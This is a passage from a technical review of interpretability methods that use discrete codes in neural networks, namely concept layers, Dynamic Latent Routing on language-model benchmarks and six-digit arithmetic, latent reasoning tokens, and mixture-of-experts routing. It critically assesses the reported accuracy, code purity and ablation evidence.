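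The training also penalises linear dependence between the named and unlabelled parts. Measured dependence rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning. Even a low value would not rule out leakage, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that uncorrelated concept representations can still contain information about each other.

Guide Labs also tested steering on 72 random concepts, using a language model to rate the results from 0 to 2. After pretraining, steering expressed the chosen concept more strongly than prompting did (1.07 compared with 0.91), but the text quality was lower (0.97 compared with 1.59). Further training that included steering raised its scores to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. However, steering adds the concept's direction to the model's vectors in several layers before the concept layer, so its effect can also reach the output through u and ε.

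The accuracy lost by adding a concept layer is hard to isolate. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3% after training with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In comparisons of smaller models with and without the concept layer, Guide Labs found a small penalty that did not grow with scale. The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters.

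### Testing what the codes explain

These results suggest two measurements for any model with readable codes. The first is how well the codes alone predict the output. Researchers can record only the code numbers, train a new predictor to reproduce the model's outputs from them, and test it on new inputs. Recording code numbers instead of probabilities or vectors keeps out the extra information in a value such as 0.62. Researchers should also test an equally long list of random codes for comparison, because Mahinpei and colleagues' meaningless concepts also predicted well. For Steerling, a similar test would round the named concepts to 0 or 1, remove u and ε, and count how many of the model's next-token predictions stay the same.

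The other measurement is how far the codes control the output. Researchers can change the codes while holding the side channel fixed, then hold the codes fixed and substitute the side channel from a different input. If the output changes mainly with the side channel, the codes explain little of the output, however accurately they describe the input. This test matters for Dynamic Latent Routing because the original vector is a side channel.

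## Dynamic Latent Routing: discrete codes that steer a language model

Yu and colleagues argue that the abstractions researchers usually look for after training can be created during training. Dynamic Latent Routing fine-tunes an existing language model while teaching it to choose a numbered code for every few tokens of text. Unlike in a concept bottleneck model, nobody assigns meanings to the codes. Each code adds a vector to the existing activations in the residual stream, whereas in Codebook Features the codes replace the activations. The claim therefore depends on whether the codes come to represent anything and how much of the model's behaviour they determine.

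### How the model learns to choose codes

The method divides text into chunks of K = 4 tokens. For each chunk, a linear head takes the vector of the first token and computes a score for each of C = 32 codes, using one weighted sum per code. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Every code a has a learned steering vector vₐ, which the model adds to the residual stream at one chosen layer:

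h′ = h + s · vₐ.

The steering scale s sets how strongly the codes act. All four tokens in a chunk receive the same steering vector. A 40-token passage has ten chunks and so receives ten codes.

The head has to learn from examples of good choices, but nobody has labelled any, so training finds them with the candidate search described in the background section. The search samples a few code sequences from the head's probabilities and keeps the sequence a* that makes the training text x most probable. Yu and colleagues describe eight candidates per step in one place, but their appendix gives four for the main results. In their tests, eight did no better than four.

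Suppose the model assigns a text a log-probability of −20 without codes, and −19, −21, −17 and −20 with four candidate sequences. The procedure keeps the third, which improves on the model without codes by 3. This improvement is called the information gain, and it appears in the second of the loss's four terms:

L = −log p(x) − [log p(x | a*) − log p(x)] + α_policy · [−log π(a*)] + α_reg · KL(code pairs ‖ prior).

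The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, calculated without codes so that the model keeps learning to work without steering. The second term trains the model and the steering vectors to increase the information gain. A stop-gradient makes training treat the subtracted log p(x) as a constant, because its gradient would otherwise cancel that of the first term. The third term trains the head to increase π(a*), the probability it gives the winning sequence. This term has a weight of 0.5 for Qwen models and 0.1 for Llama models.

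The last term, with a weight of 0.1, protects against codebook collapse. It measures how often one code follows another and compares these frequencies with a Zipf distribution, in which a few options are common and many are rare. The target distribution gives zero probability to a code following itself, which discourages the model from repeating one code throughout a text.

This search can compare candidates only on a finished text, which doesn't exist yet when the model is writing a new answer. The model then relies on what the head has learned.

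The procedure follows the pattern of an algorithm called General Dijkstra Search. Yu and colleagues prove that, with this algorithm, joining shorter policies that are each optimal for an intermediate goal can produce an optimal policy for the final goal, even if rewards change over time. The proof assumes that the environment sets the rewards, but the reward here is log p(x | a), which depends on the weights being trained. The authors therefore say that the theorem "motivates rather than certifies" the method.

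### Codes inserted as tokens

Other methods put discrete codes into the token sequence instead of adding vectors to the residual stream. The simplest, Pause Tokens, inserts copies of one learned token, which gives the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. Token Assorted replaces part of the model's written reasoning with codes from a VQ-VAE. Abstract-CoT, the method of *Thinking Without Words* (2026), has the model write invented tokens instead of reasoning in words. In one published example, the tokens are named only by letters, so a reader can't tell from them what the model was working out.

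In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce Discrete Latent Reasoning, which makes it possible to translate such tokens back into words. They turned about a million pieces of written mathematical reasoning into images and used an image-reading network to compress each image into a short series of vectors. They then replaced each vector with the nearest of 10,000 codes and trained a decoder to reconstruct the text from the codes.

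The codes next became part of a language model's vocabulary through three stages of training. The first stage trained only the layers that connect the codes to the model. The second trained the whole model to write codes between a question and its answer. The third used reinforcement learning to reward both correct answers and codes whose decoded text led a second model to the correct answer.

On four sets of arithmetic word problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 62.9% with about five codes per problem. It averaged 48.1% when trained to answer without reasoning and 79.2% with about 105 tokens of written reasoning. The codes gave nearly half the benefit of written reasoning at about a twentieth of the length.

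The decoded text is less reliable than it looks. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find his weekly distance. The decoded reasoning has him running "180 miles in a sprint" and reaches 540 miles, while the reference solution multiplies nine sprints by 60 metres. In another, the decoder changed Eliza's name to Ethan and turned her overtime pay into "extra comic pays". Chang and colleagues regard such errors as inconsequential, but a decoder trained on a million solutions can produce plausible arithmetic that the codes only partly specify. To show that the model used the decoded steps, researchers would have to change a code and check that the answer changes accordingly.

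Inserting codes as tokens does not create a bottleneck. Later tokens can attend to the continuous vectors the model computed at each code's position, and these can hold far more information than the code's number. In Pause Tokens, the extreme case, the inserted tokens are all identical, so any benefit must come from those vectors. Dynamic Latent Routing also lets information bypass the codes, but it doesn't lengthen the text or replace the model's written reasoning.

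### Accuracy after fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned four Qwen3 models and two Llama 3.2 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on small amounts of data. They used four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), ScienceQA (multiple-choice science questions), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps) and CommonsenseQA. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, Dynamic Latent Routing scored on average 6.6 percentage points higher than ordinary fine-tuning.

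An important control uses a codebook with a single code. The model then adds the same learned vector to every chunk, so it makes no choices that a reader could interpret. The table shows the control's results on five of the pairs.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | One code | 32 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 30.9% | 38.4% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, StrategyQA | 52.5% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
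| Qwen3-4B, CommonsenseQA | 82.5% | 81.1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 78.9% | 78.9% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceQA | 61.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% |

Across the five models with at least a billion parameters, the average gain is 6.8 points with 32 codes and 2.7 with one, so about 40% of the improvement does not require choosing among codes. On GSM8K, a single code accounts for 7.5 of the 10.2 points gained by Llama 3.2 1B, but none of the gain for Qwen3-8B.

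Some of that 40% may come from more training computation. The runs used the same data and number of steps, but even the one-code version trains on each text twice per step, once with steering and once without. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same amount of computation would show how much this matters.

The gains also vary by benchmark. For the same five models, they average 11.4 points on ScienceQA and 2.9 on CommonsenseQA. The published error bars, typically two to four points either way, come from resampling the test questions, so they don't include variation between training runs with different random seeds, which could be as large. Yu and colleagues report two results for Qwen3-1.7B with one code on GSM8K, 63.5% in the main comparison and 60.0% in a test of codebook sizes, although the settings should be the same. That 3.5-point difference is larger than several of the individual gains,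 but variation of that size is unlikely to explain the average gain over 24 pairs or the 18.8 points that Qwen3-8B gained on ScienceQA.

The choice of steering layer may also inflate the results. Yu and colleagues tried up to ten layers per model and reported the best one, and the best scores in that search are the ScienceQA scores reported in the main comparison. Choosing a layer by its test score biases that score upwards. For Qwen3-8B, this bias cannot account for much of the gain, because even the worst layer reached 71.5%, almost 10 points above ordinary fine-tuning.

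Yu and colleagues also state that earlier methods with discrete codes "consistently" do worse than ordinary fine-tuning, which is true on average but not for every model and benchmark. Pause Tokens beat ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K for all five larger models, by 0.2 to 3.2 points. The method's low average comes from StrategyQA, where it scored between 25.5% and 38.8%. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so many outputs probably contained no usable answer. On the other three benchmarks together, it was about level with ordinary fine-tuning. Token Assorted beat ordinary fine-tuning by about eight points on ScienceQA for the two largest Qwen models, but did much worse on GSM8K and StrategyQA.

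### What the search contributes

Yu and colleagues tested the parts of the method on every model except Qwen3-8B. Sampling only one sequence per step, which removes the search, lowered accuracy by an average of 5.0 points, most of the gain. Always using the head's top-scoring sequence lowered accuracy by 6.9 points. All the candidates are then identical, so the head only learns to repeat its own choices.

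Removing the term that trains the head lowered scores on GSM8K and ScienceQA by an average of 9 to 10 points. Dropping the ordinary loss and training only on the text with codes lowered scores by 2 to 5 points, depending on the benchmark.

Without the Zipf term, the codebook collapsed until almost every chunk used the same code. The collapsed models should then perform like the one-code control, and they did on ScienceQA. Llama 3.2 1B scored 43.7% in both cases, and Qwen3-4B scored 64.9% after the collapse and 64.1% with one code. This agreement between separate experiments is good evidence that using a variety of codes produces the remaining gain.

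### What the codes stand for

The rest of the analysis uses ScienceQA, which labels each question with a topic such as physics or biology. Training did not use these labels. The trained models used between 31% of the 32 codes (about ten, in Qwen3-1.7B) and 100% (in Llama 3.2 3B). The steering vectors pointed in clearly different directions, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.28.

Yu and colleagues tested whether codes relate to topics by measuring the topic purity of code sequences that appeared more than 30 times. A head that selected codes at random would score 0.17. The learned sequences consistently scored higher, and longer sequences were purer than shorter ones. They conclude that the codes form increasingly specialised combinations.

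There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. Many ScienceQA questions share a template, and similar wording leads to similar codes. Two of the published examples ask which of two sentences contains a vague pronoun reference, one about Ariel and the other about Lauren. Apart from the name, the sentences are nearly the same, and both questions received exactly the same 14 codes:

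3 4 3 1 4 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 3.

A long code sequence can therefore be pure because it identifies a template that only one topic uses. Testing purity on questions with new wording would separate the two explanations.

Yu and colleagues then tested the removal of four codes, one at a time, from each Qwen model. Accuracy on ScienceQA fell by an average of 2.7 points for the 0.6B model and by 0.7 to 1.3 points for the others. Accuracy in some subjects changed by more, in both directions. Removing code 0 from the 0.6B model lowered accuracy in physics by 4.0 points and raised it in biology by 3.6. Each model has its own codebook, so code 0 in one model is unrelated to code 0 in another. Removing code 0 from the 1.7B model raised accuracy on writing strategies by 4.8 points, and removing code 0 from the 4B model raised accuracy in chemistry by 9.8.

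The published examples suggest what the codes might be doing. When asked for the genotype, or gene combination, behind an animal's short fur, the 0.6B model with code 0 answered "short fur", the visible trait. Without the code, it gave the correct genotype, FF. The 4B model with code 0 classified a can of soda fizzing over as a chemical change. Without the code, it correctly called this a physical change, because the gas merely escapes. Yu and colleagues propose that the 4B model's code 0 leads it to classify changes by how they look.

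That proposal remains a hypothesis. The examples all come from combinations of model, topic and code that Yu and colleagues chose to highlight, and they include only answers that went from wrong to right. To test the proposal properly, researchers would need to predict which new questions a code affects before they remove it.

The way code 0 was removed also makes the results harder to interpret. In the published traces, seemingly random codes replace it. The three consecutive zeros in the sequence above became 20, 26 and 9 for Ariel's question and 30, 26 and 27 for Lauren's, although the original codes were identical. The test therefore combines the loss of code 0 with the effect of inserting unusual codes. Code 0 was also very common, filling five of the 14 positions in that sequence, so removing it disturbs much of the text. The opposite effects by topic show that the codes matter in different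 ways for different questions, but they do not establish that a code has one meaning.

### How much of the answer depends on the codes

Setting the scale s to zero gives a clearer measure, since it removes the codes' entire contribution while the rest of the network continues to run. Ablations often put a network into a state that never occurred in training, but here the first term of the loss trained the model without steering at every step. Yu and colleagues also ran each model with its codes replaced by random ones. The table compares their ScienceQA results with those of ordinary fine-tuning.

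| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Learned codes | Steering off | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.4% | 64.1% | 57.7% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4% | 72.3% | 60.1% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 80.6% | 63.2% | 68.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 49.1% | 36.2% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.7% | 63.3% | 59.9% | 60.7% |

Without steering, Qwen3-8B drops from 80.6% to 63.2%, close to the 61.8% it reaches with ordinary fine-tuning. Steering therefore accounts for 17.4 of the 18.8 points gained over ordinary fine-tuning, or 93%. The other Qwen models show the same pattern, including the 0.6B model, which falls from 55.3% to 49.1%. Llama 3.2 1B ends slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 3B is the exception and keeps about half of its gain without codes, so its weights must have improved in a way that doesn't depend on steering.

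The results with random codes separate the effect of choosing the right code from the effect of any steering at all. With random codes, Qwen3-8B still scores 7.1 points above ordinary fine-tuning. The one-code control scores 4.6 points above ordinary fine-tuning, so the two tests roughly agree. Choosing the right codes adds another 12 to 14 points for this model, which is the best evidence in the study that the codes contain something the model uses.

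The codes seem to account for the method's improvement, but Qwen3-8B still scores 63.2% without them. Most of what the model needs to answer the questions therefore passes through the continuous vectors, which someone reading only the codes cannot see.

The change in accuracy is also only a net figure. Removing steering could correct some wrong answers, as removing code 0 did, while making a larger number of right answers wrong. Counting the individual answers that change would better estimate the codes' influence. The analyses also don't test how well the codes alone predict the output, so a person who has learned the meaning of every code still doesn't know how much of an answer those meanings determine.

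### The capacity of the codes

The number of codes limits what such a predictor could achieve. One choice from 32 carries at most log₂(32) = 5 bits. Each choice covers four tokens, so the codes carry at most 1.25 bits per token. A 100-token answer has 25 codes, which carry at most 125 bits. By comparison, the residual stream of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model holds 4,096 numbers per token, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each.

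The actual rate is lower, because the model doesn't use all its codes equally often. If Qwen3-1.7B used its ten active codes equally, they would carry about 3.3 bits per chunk, or 0.8 bits per token. In the sequence of 14 codes above, code 0 appears five times, code 1 four times, code 3 three times and code 4 twice. Those frequencies give 1.9 bits per chunk, or less than half a bit per token, though one short sequence is too little to estimate a model's average rate.

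Increasing the codebook from 32 to 64 codes barely changed accuracy. Choosing a code for every token allows up to 5 bits per token but lowered accuracy on nearly every benchmark, in one case by 13 points. Shorter chunks mean longer code sequences, which are harder to search with the same number of candidates, so the search may be limiting accuracy, rather than the codebook size.

Even at 1.25 bits per token, the codes can select between two ways of approaching a question, such as naming a gene or a visible trait, and the rest of the network can then produce the words. Because the codes are discrete, they also avoid the kind of leakage that fractional values allow in concept bottleneck models. But such a small record can at best show which of a few modes the model was in, not everything that went into an answer.

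### The claim of cheaper interpretation

Yu and colleagues also say that their codes allow interpretation at "orders-of-magnitude lower cost" than methods applied after training. They infer this from the small number of codes, and their experiments do not compare time, money or human effort with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Labeling 32 codes is clearly less work than labeling 16,000 SAE features.

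Having fewer codes to label saves only a little money, since Paulo and colleagues estimated that automatically describing 16,000 features costs about $3 and basic checks cost less than $100. Fewer labels also mean less detail, because a set of 32 codes has to cover every question in the benchmark, while an SAE can have separate features for genotypes, carbon dioxide and pronouns. A fair comparison would measure how much each method costs to answer the same question about a model equally well.

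Training with the codes takes more compute. If a forward pass takes roughly one unit and a backward pass two, ordinary fine-tuning takes three units per step. Dynamic Latent Routing takes three for the text without codes, three for the text with the winning codes, and one for each candidate. That makes 10 units with four candidates and 14 with eight, or about three to five times as much as ordinary fine-tuning. Reusing the outputs of the layers before the steering point would reduce the total. Trying several layers for each model adds whole training runs.

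This work has to be repeated for every fine-tuning run, because each run learns a new codebook and somebody has to work out its meanings. An SAE also needs training, but researchers can reuse it and its labels for as long as they study the same model. Dynamic Latent Routing compares best when a developer already wants the higher accuracy, because the search that improves performance also produces the codes, with no further training. Yu and colleagues have not tried to name all the codes in any of these six language models, but they do attempt it for a small transformer trained on arithmetic, where the correct steps are known in advance.

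## Dynamic Latent Routing on six-digit arithmetic, where the algorithm is known

Arithmetic is a good test of Dynamic Latent Routing because anyone can work out the correct answer and the carry into every column. Yu and colleagues used the method to train small transformers on six-digit addition and subtraction, then compared the resulting codes with a carry mechanism that other researchers had found in ordinary transformers after training.

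### The carry circuit found after training

Addition is awkward for a model that writes from left to right, because the first digit of the answer can depend on the last column. The sum 555 + 448 = 1003 starts with a 1 only because 5 + 8 makes a carry, which then passes through two columns that each add up to 9. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), by Quirke and Barez, treats making a carry, using a carry and passing a carry through a column that adds up to 9 as separate subtasks. Their one-layer model was 99% accurate but failed when a carry had to pass through several columns. For 555 + 446, it gave 0901 instead of 1001.

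Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 models, most of them with two or three layers. They tested each on a million problems, and 29 models got fewer than ten wrong. In their account, the accurate models sort the two digits in each column into one of three states:

- **No carry:** the digits add up to 8 or less.
- **Carry:** they add up to 10 or more.
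- **Uncertain:** they add up to 9, so the column passes on a carry only if it receives one.

An uncertain column then takes the state of the column to its right. The units column is never uncertain, because it can't receive a carry, so this rule eventually settles every column.

The researchers began with the outputs of attention heads, not with this algorithm. They recorded these outputs on many problems and used principal component analysis to plot them along the directions in which they varied most. The points formed three clusters, which matched the three states. The researchers then ran an automated search of each model for heads and feed-forward layers that read the right digits in an order the algorithm allows, and removed each candidate to see whether the expected errors appeared. All 27 accurate models that could do addition had the full set of parts.

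They tested four models more thoroughly by copying activations from one problem into another. When the copied activations changed only the carry that decided a digit, only that digit changed. Copying activations from control problems with the same carry had no such effect. In a five-digit model, they also kept only the 48 of 152 parts they had identified and replaced the others with their average outputs. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 random parts instead.

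This evidence has gaps. In a model that both added and subtracted, the search missed about ten heads because removing any one of them did little harm. The three-way split also has less causal support than the carry. According to the copying experiments, each column first computes a yes-or-no value for whether it makes a carry, and later, close to where it writes the answer, the model works out carries that pass through several columns. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a similar split in two-layer models. The first layer mostly adds the digits, and the second determines which positions need a carried one and adds it.

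### One addition with its codes

The main model in Yu and colleagues' study has two layers, one attention head and about 100,000 parameters. They trained it on 100,000 examples. It has 30 codes and selects one for each digit of the answer, instead of one for every four tokens. The codes also seem to enter the sequence as extra tokens rather than as vectors added to the residual stream, since Yu and colleagues describe each one as a symbol the model emits.

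Their example is 959,271 + 040,756 = 1,000,027.

| Column | Digits | Sum | Carry in | Answer digit | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 + 6 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Tens | 7 + 5 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Hundreds | 2 + 7 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 or 6 |
| Thousands | 9 + 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 or 6 |
| Ten thousands | 5 + 4 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 or 6 |
| Hundred thousands | 9 + 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 or 6 |

The tens column produces a carry, which passes through four nines and becomes the leading 1. Code 3 marks the column where nothing happens, code 16 marks the source of the carry, and codes 2 and 6 mark the columns it passes through. Yu and colleagues describe code 6 in two ways, as marking the edge of the run of nines and as belonging with code 2.

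Yu and colleagues stress that the carry structure is readable from the codes without probing. But a reader can't learn anything about carries from "3, 16, 2" alone. To interpret the numbers, Yu and colleagues compared them with a list of subtasks, adapted from one that Quirke and colleagues had needed post hoc analysis to produce.

The codes also may not show how the model works out a carry. Yu and colleagues call the first answer position the overflow position, which suggests that the model writes the leading digit first. To choose the right code there, the model must first calculate in its continuous vectors whether a carry from the lower digits will reach that position. The code would then record the result but not the steps.

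### Accuracy on small models

Yu and colleagues compared Dynamic Latent Routing with ordinary training for three small architectures and several amounts of data. Each cell gives the accuracy of ordinary training, then the accuracy with codes.

| Architecture | 10,000 examples | 25,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10% / 19% | 32% / 26% | 44% / 65% | – | 49% / 65% |
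| 1 layer, 3 heads | 36% / 52% | 46% / 60% | 53% / 72% | – | 67% / 83% |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 16% / 36% | 40% / 55% | 59% / 87% | 75% / 87% | 73% / 95% |

The codes helped in 12 of the 13 comparisons with ordinary training. Ordinary training did better only for the two-head model with 25,000 examples, where Yu and colleagues note that accuracy was still rising when training stopped. On carries through six columns, the codes helped in all 13 comparisons, by up to 50 points. The advantage doesn't always grow with the length of the carry, though Yu and colleagues suggest it does. For the two-layer model with 75,000 examples, the advantage was 12 points overall but only 5 on the longest carries.

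These comparisons lack the one-code control used for the language models. If each code is an extra token, some of the 22-point gain in the last column may come from having more positions for computation, which even identical Pause Tokens provide.

The networks are also deliberately too small for the task. Quirke and colleagues found that the smallest network to reduce the error substantially had two layers with three heads. Their models had about 10 million parameters and trained on one to four million examples, usually in less than an hour on one GPU. Many exceeded 99.999% accuracy without any codes. Dynamic Latent Routing gets more out of a tiny network and a small dataset, but training without codes can already produce an accurate addition model with a known mechanism.

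### How the model gets its codes in a test

During training, the search uses the correct answer to rank candidate codes. If it did the same at test time, the chosen codes would leak part of that answer to the model. Picking the best of four candidates, for example, can reveal up to 2 bits of information about the answer.

Yu and colleagues write that they insert codes during their arithmetic tests through a "search-then-recurse procedure (matching training)". They also state that the model writes each digit from its own earlier output and never receives the correct digits. The learned head therefore probably proposes the codes without using the correct answer, as it does when the language models answer new questions. But the description leaves out how the search ranks candidates without the answer. The 95% figure depends on this detail, which should be clear from the code once Yu and colleagues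 release it.

### How pure the codes are

The test set has 2,600 problems, many built to contain long carries or borrows, and the main model used 23 of its 30 codes on this set. Yu and colleagues assigned every answer position to one of ten subtasks, five for addition and five for subtraction. They report that most codes have a purity of at least 70% against these subtasks. The table shows seven codes for which they give both a purity and a count.

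| Code | Uses | Most common subtask | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 719 | Addition: a carry passes through a run of nines | 93% |
| 23 | 687 | Subtraction: a borrow passes through a run of equal digits | 88% |
| 14 | 1,242 | Subtraction: a borrow passes through a run of equal digits | 73% |
| 6 | 1,438 | Addition: a carry passes through a run of nines | 52% |
| 1 | 6,359 | Subtraction: no borrow | 24% |
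| 20 | 283 | Subtraction: a borrow arrives | 24% |
| 5 | 1,377 | Subtraction: a borrow arrives | 21% |

Counting each code equally, however often the model uses it, makes the codebook look purer than it is in practice. With seven answer digits per problem, the model chose 18,200 codes in total, and 35% of these were code 1, which Yu and colleagues call a general-purpose fallback. The seven codes in the table account for two-thirds of all choices, and only 40% of those choices fall in the code's main subtask. Even if every other choice were pure, average purity over all choices would be 60%.

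The high purities also need to be compared with a baseline. Most codes appear at only one or two positions in the answer, and code 21 appears almost entirely in additions. If most additions in the test set have a carry running through code 21's position, a code that recorded only the position and the operation would also have high purity. Yu and colleagues report the purity of randomly chosen codes for ScienceQA but not for arithmetic.

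Some of the reported purities are inconsistent. Code 5 has a purity of 21% in the table above, where its main subtask is "a borrow arrives", but 65% elsewhere in the study, where its main subtask is "no borrow". Code 20 has 24% here and 84% elsewhere, also with a different subtask. Code 6 drops from 52% to 27%. The figures may come from different training runs, in which the same code number would refer to unrelated codes. Until Yu and colleagues explain the differences, no single code's purity is reliable.

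### Whether both methods found the same abstraction

Yu and colleagues conclude that their codes rediscover the three states Quirke and colleagues found, and they match code 21 to the uncertain state. But a column is uncertain whenever its digits add to 9, whether or not a carry arrives. About 95% of code 21's uses are on columns that add to 9, and in 93% of its uses a carry is passing through. Unless the test set contains few columns that add to 9 and receive no carry, a code for uncertainty should often appear on those too, and code 21 rarely does. It fits a carry the model has already resolved, which belongs to a later step of the algorithm.

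For the other two states, Yu and colleagues refer to groups of codes without naming them. The example suggests that code 3 means "no carry", but elsewhere they list its most common subtask as receiving a carry, at 44%. Training without carry labels therefore produced codes that contain information about carries, but the evidence that the codes divide the problem into the same three states is much weaker.

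### Automatic descriptions

With an unfamiliar task, there would be no list of subtasks to compare the codes with. To test this situation, Yu and colleagues gave Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the ten examples in which the network had chosen each code most confidently. Haiku wrote a one-sentence description of each code. Yu and colleagues published eight of these descriptions, which are shortened here.

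| Code | Most common subtask | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Carry arrives (47%) | Tens digit in additions, whatever the carry |
| 1 | Carry arrives (30%) | Fourth digit, when a carry arrives |
| 2 | Carry arrives (70%) | Units digit is 0, when the units add up to 10 or more |
| 3 | Carry arrives (44%) | Hundreds digit, when a carry arrives from the tens |
| 5 | No borrow (65%) | Units digit of the result is 0, in several subtasks |
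| 6 | Carry arrives (27%) | Units digit of the result is 0, whatever the carry |
| 8 | No borrow (26%) | Tens digit, with various carry states |
| 10 | Borrow arrives (41%) | Subtractions in which a borrow must pass along |

Only the descriptions of codes 1, 3 and 10 match the true subtasks, although Yu and colleagues say that the descriptions match. The description of code 2 is about making a carry in the units column, which can never receive one, and those of codes 0 and 6 explicitly rule out any role for the carry. Codes 5 and 6 have nearly the same description, though their main subtasks differ.

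Using only the most confident examples may have made the descriptions too narrow, as Paulo and colleagues found for sparse autoencoder features. Nobody checked whether these descriptions predict a code's uses on new problems. The descriptions may also be right about something the subtask labels miss. Three of the eight mention a result of 0. A choice among 30 codes can carry 4.9 bits and a digit takes only 3.3, so a code could specify the answer digit. Measuring how well each code predicts that digit would show how often codes do this.

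### Replacing the codes

To test whether the model needs its codes, Yu and colleagues shuffled them within each problem, replaced them with random codes from the codebook, or replaced every code with the embedding of an "unknown" token.

| Problems | Learned codes | Shuffled | Random | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition without carries | 100% | 24% | 28% | 0% |
| Carry through 3 columns | 96% | 28% | 14% | 0% |
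| Carry through 4 columns | 99% | 25% | 13% | 0% |
| Carry through 5 columns | 99% | 23% | 19% | 0% |
| Carry through 6 columns | 97% | 27% | 15% | 0% |
| Borrow through 5 columns | 57% | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| All problems | 95.5% | 26.6% | 12.3% | 0.1% |

The fall to 0.1% shows that the model doesn't ignore its codes, but not how much of the calculation they contain. Yu and colleagues take it as confirmation that the codes "carry the computation rather than merely annotating it". However, nothing in the study suggests that the model ever trained with the placeholder, and an unfamiliar vector in front of every digit can disrupt a network whatever the original vectors meant.

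Results on problems without carries make this a serious concern. These problems only require the model to add each pair of digits, so losing information about carries should do little harm. Yet the model got none of them right with the placeholder, compared with 28% with random codes, which are often wrong but familiar. At least part of the collapse must therefore come from the placeholder itself. Quirke and colleagues also found that the choice of replacement mattered. When they replaced the unneeded parts of their five-digit model with averages, retained accuracy was 94%, but it was only 62% with outputs from other problems.

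Random codes are a better test, and they leave much of the calculation intact. If an answer counts as correct only when all seven digits are right, and errors are independent across digits, a score of 12.3% means about 74% of digits were correct. Guessing would get 10% of digits right. The independence assumption is rough, but the model evidently gets much of the information about each digit from the continuous vectors, even when its codes are wrong. The weights also adapted to the codes in training, so the drop overstates how much the task requires them. The same architecture reached 73% with ordinary training and no codes.

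In Yu and colleagues' results on long carries, random codes do more harm than shuffled codes at all four lengths, although one of their summaries states the opposite. Elsewhere they acknowledge this result and explain that a shuffled code often comes from another carry column and so belongs to "the right family". A simpler explanation may be that codes repeat, so shuffling often puts the same code back in a position. If code 2 fills four of the seven positions in the worked example and three other codes fill one each, shuffling leaves the original code in place at 39% of positions on average, compared with 3% for random codes.

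### Repairing wrong answers

Yu and colleagues also tried to correct the model's mistakes by changing one code at a time. For each wrong answer, they tried the other 29 codes at each of five positions, up to 145 swaps, and checked the results against the correct answer. At each of the first three positions, at least one swap corrected the answer for 27–31% of the mistakes. At the other two, the rates were 8% and 2%.

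These rates show that changing one code often corrects a mistake. The search requires the correct answer, so the rates don't show that anyone could have found the right code without it. Because a digit has only ten possible values, some of the 29 swaps may also produce the right digit by luck. In a related test that moved codes between addition and subtraction, the success rate was 93.5%, but random codes reached 75.5%.

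A fixed rule would be more useful because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The best one replaced code 16 with code 25 at the second position, which fixed ten wrong answers and broke five correct ones. This result could be partly chance, since the rule was chosen from several thousand possible ones, and Yu and colleagues don't report testing it on fresh problems. It is also puzzling that all ten fixes were on carries through four to six columns, because with 100 problems of each length, the accuracies in the table above leave only five mistakes to fix.

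A stronger experiment would predict the effect of a swap in advance. In 959,271 + 040,716 = 999,987, the hundreds column sums to 9 but receives no carry. If the code from the hundreds column of the earlier example means that a carry is passing through, inserting it here should turn the 9 into a 0. Quirke and colleagues made such predictions for their copied activations, as did Tamkin and colleagues for the state codes in their finite-state machine. A similar experiment could confirm, digit by digit, Yu and colleagues' belief that shuffled codes lead to systematic carry errors.

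## Expert routing in large language models: discrete choices that were not designed to be read

Dynamic Latent Routing adds discrete codes to a model that would otherwise have none, but many large language models already make discrete choices in every layer to save computation. In these mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, a small component called the router picks a few sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) note in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten top-ranked models with published architectures were all MoE models at the time. The indices of the chosen experts form an input-dependent code that anyone running the model can record. Nobody trained these codes to be understood, so they are a good test of whether discreteness alone makes a code readable.

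### How the router chooses

An MoE layer replaces a transformer's feed-forward part with N experts, each of which is a smaller feed-forward network. For a token's vector x, the router computes one score per expert, zᵢ = rᵢ · x, where rᵢ is a learned vector. A softmax turns the scores into weights gᵢ. The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs:

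y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts whose router vectors are the four code vectors from the background section. For x = (0.9, 0.2), the weights are about 0.50, 0.25, 0.08 and 0.17. With k = 2, the layer runs experts 1 and 2 and returns 0.50 · E₁(x) + 0.25 · E₂(x). Some models first rescale the two weights to add up to 1.

The router selects experts much as codes are selected from a codebook, but the chosen experts receive all of x instead of a code vector. The expert numbers therefore record which functions ran but not their inputs. The residual stream also carries x past the layer.

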